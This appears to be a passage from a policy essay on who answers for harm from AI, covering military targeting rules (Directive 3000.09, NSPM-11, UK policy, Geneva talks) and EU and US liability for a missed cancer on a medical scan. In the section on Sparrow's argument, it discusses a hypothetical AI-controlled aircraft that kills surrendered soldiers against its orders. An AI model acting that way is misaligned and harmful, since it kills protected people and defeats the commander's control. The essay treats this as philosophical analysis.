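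American law has a similar gap. ABC17 News reports that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill and for the consequences, but sets no explicit limits on where AI may contribute to those decisions.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine before using it whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

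A lawyer who reviews a guided bomb can rely largely on tests of where it lands. For a drone that recognises tanks, she would also need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, in what weather and terrain, and what it does when the image is unclear. She does not need an explanation of each recognition, but one could help her find a fault. For instance, if a heat map suggested that the drone was responding to desert sand around the tanks, she would have reason to doubt that it would work in a forest.

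Weapons reviews have serious limits. A state examines its own weapons and does not have to publish the result, and only a minority of states seem to hold reviews regularly. A software update can change a weapon after lawyers have approved it. A program that only recommends targets to a human may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that reads those terms narrowly could install such a program in its headquarters without an Article 36 review, even though the program might influence more attacks than any single weapon.

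### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the reply to London on interpretable medical AI, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that better rules could not solve the problem. He imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nobody ordered the attack or expected it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

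1. States may fight only in ways that leave somebody who can fairly answer for the killing.
2. It is unfair to blame people for actions they could neither control nor predict.
3. The programmers could not control or predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience, and they may have warned the buyer about this.
4. The commander could not do so either, because her orders do not determine which targets the machine chooses.
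5. The machine cannot take the blame, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for the deaths.
7. States should not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that minimal respect for enemies means valuing their lives enough that someone should accept responsibility for ending them. He cites child soldiers as an example of people who can act independently without being fully responsible.

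The most common reply is to reject the fourth premise and hold the commander responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon. On this view, she knows she cannot fully control it, so she must limit where, when and against what it operates. If she still cannot predict its behaviour well enough, she is at fault for using it. Similarly, an officer who fires artillery into a crowded town is not excused by not knowing which houses the shells would hit.

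Sparrow could answer that this blames the commander for taking a risk, not for killing the prisoners. If she tested the aircraft thoroughly, confined it to an empty stretch of desert and had every reason to expect it to spare soldiers who surrendered, then the risk she took was reasonable, and nobody is to blame if the aircraft kills them anyway.

That is true, but it is also true when a well-maintained missile veers off course. The law accepts that some wrongful deaths in war have no individual culprit, so Sparrow's first premise is stricter than the law and would count against many ordinary weapons. He would probably reply that a missile does not choose its victims. That difference probably matters little if the aircraft's designers could have tested how it responds to people who surrender.

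Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case for the reply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones might search the area for them one by one. If the drones' attacks then violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

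Tanks can be expected to scatter, so the commander should have decided beforehand whether the drones could keep searching, for how long and over what area, and she can answer for that decision. But if the software gave her no way to set such limits, or the manufacturer had hidden how the drones behave when a formation breaks up, much of the blame belongs to the people who sold and bought the system. The reply to Sparrow therefore works only if commanders get good information about their weapons. Otherwise they become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

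### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that some leaders in the department saw the original review process as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons, and that the department updated the policy in 2023 to make it clearer.

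The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It distinguishes between levels of autonomy, which Just Security illustrates with real drones:

| Level | What the weapon can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Anduril's Altius drone in its reported use, with an operator making the final decision |
| Operator-supervised | Select and attack targets while an operator watches and can intervene | The Altius as Anduril has marketed it |
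| Autonomous | Select and attack targets without further human intervention | Russia's V2U drone, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

The Altius appears twice because its level depends on how an army uses it. An inspector who examined only the drone could not tell whether a human had approved a particular attack.

At every level, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a team planning to bomb a building may have days. But the vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove, because an officer can nearly always argue that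 the level was appropriate in the circumstances.

The directive provides a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human intervention, and it does not require a human in the loop. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who maintained that, under the directive, a human "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

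The directive also requires designers to choose appropriate technology and data, which must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The word "by" means that staff must be able to explain the technology themselves, presumably to a commander or an investigator, and not just have an engineer explain it to them. But the directive does not entitle victims, the public or anyone else outside the department to hear that explanation. Like DARPA's research programme, it is mainly concerned with the people who use the system. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, see what the system is doing and know how to switch its functions on and off.

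Another requirement is that a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from an operator. A swarm of drones built to this standard would not go on hunting the scattered tanks indefinitely. A commander can use this limit without an explanation of how the drones recognise a tank.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the original approval no longer covers it, which partly addresses the problem of software updates. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that target equipment to defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks.

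The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2023 Breaking Defense, a trade publication, inferred from a Pentagon statement that either no programme had met the conditions for a review or every programme that met them had received a waiver. Congress has since included a provision on the waivers in the defence act for 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

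The directive's most important limit is that it applies only to weapons. This appears to leave out software that finds and recommends targets, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven once let a team of 20 do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that American forces had used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days (about 340 a day), according to a Breaking Defense report cited by Fudan University.

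If an officer approves each of Maven's recommendations and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb, no autonomous weapon is involved, even if the officer gave the target little thought. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a single weapon system. This would bring software like Maven under the directive, although reviewers would have to decide which of the many programs in a headquarters belonged to the sequence.

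### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the associated guidance. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI.

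NSPM-11 requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to comply with the law. It mentions neither transparency nor explanation. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. People can often do both without knowing why the system behaved as it did.

The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for specific obligations: to avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and to protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It mentions foreign civilians only in the introduction, which refers to precise operations that minimise harm to them. The laws of war still protect those civilians, but the memorandum does not make commanders answer to anyone new for civilian deaths. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government,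 and part of the policy is to be in a classified annex.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no rewritten directive appears to be public, and the 2023 version is the latest available text. The department may have met the deadline without releasing a new version, but Congress and the public cannot tell from published documents whether it has kept the requirement for explainable technology.

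The department has disclosed equally little about its suppliers. Senator Elizabeth Warren (Warren (2026)) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems but had given virtually no details of the contracts.

Michael Horowitz, the former official in charge of the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put the central role of human decisions into law. A defence secretary could not change a statute by issuing a new directive.

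### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about what it is doing, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets.

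The record-keeping rule comes closest to a duty to explain, but "logic" could mean several things. For a simple weapon, it could be the rule the software applied, such as attacking any radar that transmits on a certain frequency. For a neural network, it could be the sensor image, the software version and the confidence score, or a post-hoc explanation of the result. Investigators need the image, version and score more, because they can use them to rerun the software, whereas a post-hoc explanation may be wrong. Congress could remove the doubt by listing what the system must store.

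The draft also provides for a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses reveal faults before anyone dies. If a drone locked on to an ambulance before an operator stopped it, a single unit might dismiss the incident as bad luck, but if several units reported the same thing, engineers could look for the cause. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to make sure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the office may struggle to do this because the Pentagon has asked for two-thirds less money for it.

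The draft does not oppose autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It bars AI from deciding whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but does not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would have people supervise, intervene in or end a weapon's use of force, guaranteeing human responsibility "when appropriate given system design". On one reading, a manufacturer could design a weapon so that human responsibility was inappropriate, contrary to the bill's title.

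The House addressed target-finding software more directly. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House draft included guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. That description fits Maven, which the 2023 directive does not seem to cover.

The Senate committee formally reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text that negotiators produced from the two bills. Negotiators can rewrite or drop provisions at this stage, and Congress still has to pass the compromise. The June draft therefore shows what the committee's senators wanted, but does not yet bind the Pentagon.

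### British policy

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it directly. Its main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), of November 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares JSP 936's standard of "appropriate human oversight" with the American standard. A broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context.

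| | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 and the broader policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | AI throughout defence, including software that is not part of a weapon |
| Human role | Appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | Appropriate oversight, with involvement that suits the context |
| Who must understand the system | Relevant personnel and trained operators | Relevant individuals |
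| Internal responsibility | Senior officials approve certain weapons | Defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI |
| Right to an explanation for people harmed | None | None |

The main advantage of the British policy is its wider scope. A program that recommends targets comes under JSP 936 even if a person fires every weapon, so officials should consider its risks and name someone responsible for it. The British wording on the human role is hardly more precise than the American. "Oversight" may even be weaker than "judgment", since a person can oversee a system without deciding anything.

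Both documents are internal policies that a government can change without its legislature's approval. They can help a superior discipline an officer, but they are much less useful to an outsider who wants to hold the ministry to account.

### The Geneva talks

An international treaty could give states a common standard. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

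The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the 128 member states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the result a "watered-down agreement". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended it as a significant step forward, because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

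Jurist describes the main positions on a binding protocol for autonomous weapons. The United States preferred non-binding norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for humanitarian concerns to be weighed against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

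Russia is right that existing law covers these weapons, since the duty to verify a target does not depend on who or what selected it. But existing law does not specify how much a human must decide, how long a weapon may search for targets or what records it must keep. A commander could comply with every written rule and still leave investigators unable to establish what happened. Voluntary norms could fill some of these gaps more quickly than a treaty, and cautious armies might follow them. They would be least useful after a disputed strike, when a state under pressure could decide that a norm did not apply. But a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

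The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Its 2021 proposals include a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because this test concerns effects, an opaque drone might pass it if the drone could attack only warships in an empty stretch of sea and had done so reliably in trials. A drone with perfectly readable rules might fail it in a city, because nobody could predict who would walk into its path. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however explainable they are.

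### An explanation before, during and after a strike

On 28 February 2026, early in the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school. NOTUS reports that the United States mistakenly attacked the school after labelling it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Iranian state media said at least 168 children were killed, according to ABC17 News. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault. CBS News could not independently verify whether Anthropic's Claude, an AI model available to the military, was used in the strike.

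If the data were outdated, the mistake resembles the one in Helena's file, where the city still listed a daughter who had moved to Canada. The kind of explanation most XAI methods produce might have helped little. A program could truthfully have reported that it recommended the building because a database listed it as military. An officer would have found this convincing unless she also saw how old the entry was.

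The most useful information before a strike is therefore whatever tells people which targets to doubt. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. Suppose that 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in a day, each working for 12 hours. They would have 20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes for each target. Suppose also that 20 targets rest on outdated records, and that 15 of these are among the 150 oldest entries:

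| How the team uses its day | Time for each target checked | Outdated records in the group checked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 1,000 targets | 14.4 minutes | 20 |
| Checks 150 targets at random | 96 minutes | About 3 |
| Checks the 150 oldest entries | 96 minutes | 15 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a date beside each target could save more lives than an analysis of the model. Sorting has limits, though, because the last method would leave five outdated records unchecked, and a quarter of an hour may be too short to notice any of them. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target, and unless the targets are urgent, it is usually feasible to attack fewer of them in a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, has said that humans will always make the final decisions, while AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into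 seconds". Both can be true, but the time AI saves helps civilians only if officers use some of it to check targets. Officers in a hurry are also prone to automation bias.

During a strike, people seldom have time for explanations. The crew of a ship under missile attack must rely on tests that others did months earlier. An operator supervising a slower weapon needs to know what it is about to attack, whether it is still inside its permitted area and whether she can still stop it. If a bus full of civilians drives up to the target, she must cancel the attack, and an explanation of why the software chose the target would only distract her. If the enemy may jam the radio link, the commander has to set conditions before launch under which the weapon will abort by itself.

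After a strike there is time for a full explanation, which has to cover more than the software. Investigators of the school strike would need to know who added the building to the database, when anyone last checked the entry, what the officer saw on her screen and how long she looked at it. Judges assess a commander by the information she had, so a copy of that screen is better evidence of her guilt or innocence than an explanation engineers produce a year later. The engineers' work can still help prevent the next mistake. But in a dispute over blame, the army has the same reason as a bank to choose a flattering explanation, so investigators should be able to run the software themselves.

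They also need staff and files. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report, which found that the department's centre for protecting civilians had lost most of its employees and abandoned a database of records. Meanwhile, the centre was building an AI assistant, which may help the remaining staff read reports faster but cannot recover records that nobody kept.

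The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible for the lawful use of AI, not the software. Bovens would agree that software cannot be accountable. But a chain of command is accountable only if some forum can question it, and for most strikes that forum is the military itself. Congressional committees can examine secret evidence, so they can check the details of a weapon better than the public can, but they depend on the department to answer. Senator Ruben Gallego had not yet received a reply to his letter to Hegseth on the new directive when he spoke to NOTUS.

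The families of the children have no right to any of this information under the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention or Directive 3000.09. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew how a program recognises a barracks could disguise one. But the United States could tell the families whether AI had recommended the school, how old the database entry was and whether a person had checked it. This would not reveal how the software works, and an enemy would gain little from it.

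## Records, burden of proof and liability for harm

If the army kept records, it could use them to answer the families of the children killed in the school strike without explaining a neural network. Similarly, civil law can require a company to keep records and allow courts to presume that a product was defective if the company fails to produce them or if the technology makes proof too difficult.

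Suppose in January 2029 a hospital in the EU scans the lungs of Marta, who is 58. An AI program that first went on sale a few weeks earlier reports nothing suspicious, and the radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later another doctor finds lung cancer that has spread. A second radiologist looks at the old scan and sees a nine-millimetre nodule, or small growth.

### The technical file

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider of a high-risk system must write a technical file before selling it and keep the file up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include:

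- the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise and the main design choices, with the reasons for them;
- where the training data came from, and how the developers labelled and cleaned them;
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- accuracy for the particular groups of people the system is meant for; and
- relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life.

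The first item comes closest to an explanation, but it describes the program as a whole and could not explain why the program missed Marta's nodule. The test reports would be more useful to her because they could show whether the developers had tried the program on scans from machines like the hospital's and how many nodules it had missed. A signature also identifies someone a court can question.

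Article 11 does not give Marta access to the file, because providers write it for regulators and for notified bodies, the organisations that assess products before sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission limit providers' duties on files and logs where medical device law already gives equal protection.

### What a log can and cannot show

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Such a log would have identified the image behind Robert Dillon's match, but Article 12 does not require it to include the other candidates or their scores. For medical software, the article specifies only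 what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after sale.

A good log of Marta's case would contain the scan, the software version, the result, and the times the radiologist opened the result and signed her report. If she signed 20 seconds after opening the scan, she could hardly have read it carefully. An expert with the scan and the same software version could rerun the program and test it on similar nodules.

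The log could not show why the program missed the nodule, or what the radiologist would have concluded alone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. It proposes that logs also cover how people and AI work together. Such logs would help investigators, but they could record the radiologist's work minute by minute and include almost nothing about the manager who decided how many scans she had to read.

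The retention period is a bigger problem for Marta. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and deployers have the same minimum, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Her doctor found the cancer after fourteen months. A hospital that had deleted the log by then could argue that it had met the minimum. Marta could reply that the Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which should be years for software that looks for slow-growing cancers. She has the better argument, but the log would still be gone even if she won.

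### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law (DLA Piper, 2025). Deployers must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

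A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This matters for AI because retraining a model, even in good faith, could erase the fault that investigators need to see.

The definition also covers incidents that cause harm only indirectly, which could include a wrong result that a doctor relies on. Yet Marta's case would probably fall outside Article 73. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law has its own reporting system with similar deadlines. Neither system is designed to get her compensation, though a report could warn other hospitals.

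The reporting duties have formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. But it is unclear whom these duties bind before the classification rules apply, and the same is true of Article 86 and the duty to register.

### What Marta must prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive covered products from before that date, so neither law covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the date to 8 December.

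Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If Marta's country failed to do so, she could not rely on the directive itself against a private company.

Marta first asks the court for evidence. She must present enough to make her claim plausible, and the old scan with the second radiologist's opinion should be enough. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who reads them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an "easily understandable manner". Under the European Union's preamble, a defendant may also have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. Marta could therefore get a readable summary of the test results, even if nobody could explain the model.

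The directive then eases her burden of proof in several situations:

| What Marta must prove | Without the presumptions | With the presumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The program was defective | Full proof, which in many countries means a high degree of probability | Nothing more, if the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if she shows a breach of a relevant safety rule or an obvious malfunction. Otherwise only that a defect is likely, if full proof would be excessively difficult |
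| She suffered damage | Full proof | Full proof |
| The defect caused the damage | Full proof | Nothing more, if this kind of damage typically results from such a defect. Otherwise only that the link is likely, if full proof would be excessively difficult |

The manufacturer can rebut every presumption. Leaving out a logging function that the law requires counts as breaking a safety rule, so a manufacturer that did this would start the case at a disadvantage. Marta can show that full proof would be excessively difficult without explaining how the AI works, or even how its characteristics make her case harder.

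A single missed nodule does not prove that the program is defective. Suppose the manufacturer advertised that the program finds 95 of every 100 nodules of this size, but disclosed tests show that it finds only 70 on scans from older machines like the hospital's. A program that performed as advertised would have missed only 5, so the shortfall accounts for 25 of the 30 misses, or 83 per cent. This assumes that the better program would find every nodule the worse one finds. Marta has now shown that the program is probably defective and that the defect probably caused it to miss her nodule, without anybody knowing how the network recognises nodules.

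She must still connect the miss with her illness. Suppose the radiologist would have acted on a warning 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that this cancer spreads in 20 of 100 patients treated at once and in 60 of 100 treated fourteen months later, so that the delay accounts for 40 of the 60 cases, or 67 per cent. Each of the three links is likely. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is:

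25/30 × 9/10 × 40/60 = 0.5

A court that demanded a high degree of probability would reject the claim. Under the reduced standard, the result could depend on whether the judge required each link to be likely or the whole chain. The directive refers to one causal link between defect and damage, which favours the manufacturer, although courts rarely multiply the probabilities of separate links. Marta's best argument is that a cancer treated too late is the typical result of a defective cancer detector. If the court agrees, it must presume the causal link, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. It might do so by running her scan through a version that performs as advertised and showing that this version misses the nodule too.

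### Manufacturer, hospital and radiologist

Marta could sue the manufacturer under the directive, but usually not the hospital or the radiologist, because the directive covers products and medical care is a service. Claims against them depend on national law, which generally requires her to show that they were careless. Some countries help patients in other ways, as German law does by presuming that a gross error in treatment caused the harm.

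How the blame divides depends on what went wrong:

| What the evidence shows | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew the program did badly on older machines and told nobody | The manufacturer |
| The manufacturer warned against older machines, but the hospital used one anyway | The hospital, and perhaps the manufacturer if it could have foreseen this |
| The program flagged the nodule and the radiologist dismissed it without good reason | The radiologist, and usually her employer |
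| The program performed as advertised and the radiologist read the scan with reasonable care | Possibly nobody |

In the second row, the warning might not fully protect the manufacturer. According to the preamble, information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse. The instructions still count towards the level of safety people can expect, so a clear warning is useful evidence for the manufacturer.

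If the program was defective and the radiologist was also careless, the manufacturer still owes Marta full compensation, but it may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. This spares the patient from working out each party's share and makes the radiologist less likely to become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. But it also encourages patients to sue the manufacturer when the hospital's staffing was the larger problem.

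A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it develops its own program, or if it substantially modifies someone else's program outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules. It would have helped people who sued over someone's fault, including the fault of an organisation that used AI. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty and that the AI's output had caused the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the output.

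In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so later that year. Member states and Parliament had been divided. Opponents argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already did enough, that nobody yet knew what gaps would remain, and that more rules would burden European companies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, presented the withdrawal as part of an effort to cut red tape.

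Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called its withdrawal a strategic mistake that would leave companies facing different rules in each country. The proposal's supporters were also right that the product rules leave large gaps. Under the preamble to the EU's Product Liability Directive, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability. If a biased program refused a qualified applicant a loan, she would have no claim under the directive. A man whom police wrongly arrested after a false match would generally have none either, and in the United States the police might also claim immunity if he sued.

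The withdrawn proposal would have helped Marta less than this debate suggests. Its preamble excluded cases in which a person made the decision and AI only gave information or advice, on the theory that the person's error would be no harder to trace than usual. The exclusion would cover a radiologist who reads a scan with advice from AI. The experiments on automation bias make the theory doubtful, because a doctor's error may come from the software's advice. The proposal would have mattered more where a program made the decision itself, as when a city refuses home care based only on a score.

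### American malpractice and product liability

In the United States, Marta would have the same possible defendants but no special presumptions in her favour. Her one advantage would be that American courts allow broad discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Her lawyers could routinely request the test results and logs, but they would need enough money to pay experts to interpret them.

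To win a malpractice claim against the radiologist, the patient would normally need an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule. Following the program's advice would not be a complete defence, and ignoring it would not automatically prove carelessness. Courts have decided very few cases about injuries from clinical AI, so nobody knows how they will judge a doctor who relied on a program with a better record than her own.

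Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the cancer case, about 79 per cent sided with the patient when AI had found the abnormality, against about 64 per cent when AI had missed it too. In the brain bleed case, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced support for the patient from 50 to 34 per cent, even without any explanation of the AI's output. Participants read a short description instead of sitting through a trial, so the experiment can only suggest how juries might react.

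The result could also encourage defensive medicine. If a radiologist knows that jurors will blame her for overruling a correct warning, she has a reason to order another test after every warning, even when she is confident that the program is wrong.

Product liability claims against the manufacturer face more obstacles in America than in the EU:

- Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case did not concern medical software.
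- In many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is difficult if nobody can say what went wrong inside the model.
- Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, whereas the EU directive treats a warning as only one part of the product's safety.
- Federal law blocks many state claims about devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process. It blocks far fewer about devices cleared through the easier route, which most AI devices have used.

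Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told *The Guardian* in October 2025 that patients may struggle to find out how an AI system works, propose a better design or prove that the AI caused the harm. He added that doctors, hospitals and manufacturers may blame one another, and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract. The EU directive addresses much of this by reducing what patients must prove and forbidding manufacturers to limit their liability to patients by contract.

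American claims over medical software can get to trial, however. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeal court revived the case of a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery. She alleged that the design of a hospital's ordering software had turned an instruction for continuous monitoring into one for occasional checks. Her experts could point to a screen and a default setting, but a patient whose nodule is missed has nothing so visible to point to.

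### Explainable systems or good paperwork

In the EU, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by defects however careful it was, so one that wanted to avoid liability would first make its program miss fewer tumours. It would then keep good records, because a company that builds in the required logging and answers the court's requests avoids two of the presumptions.

The manufacturer has less incentive to make the program explainable, and doing so could help or hurt its defence. An interpretable model could help the manufacturer prove that something else caused the harm, and a judge might decide that the patient faced no excessive difficulty in proving her case. But the model would also help her find the fault. With an opaque model, the manufacturer risks the reduced standard of proof but can still defend itself with tests. Liability would probably give most companies little reason to give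 up accuracy for interpretability.

Good records are worth rewarding if they describe work that was actually done. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants them to name the reviewer, specify when she must intervene and record what she did when the system behaved abnormally. Someone harmed by the system could use such a record in court, whereas a chart would only identify whom to blame.

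Companies may also avoid tests that could produce evidence against them. A manufacturer that never tested its program on older machines would have no damaging results to disclose. The directive partly deals with this. A company can escape liability for a defect that could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but its own ignorance is no excuse. The AI Act's technical file would also show which tests were missing.

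A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect AI developers who publish a model card and design specifications from many civil claims over errors in tools used by doctors and other professionals. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed nearly the opposite that September, with a bill to treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law.

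Lummis's bill would at least give hospitals more information about what they are buying, while the health department wants to abolish model cards for software in patient records. But under her bill, a company that honestly published a 30 per cent miss rate might owe Marta nothing, and the radiologist would be held responsible for relying on its product. The EU's approach is better because a manufacturer can use its records to defend itself against a claim but must still make a safe product.
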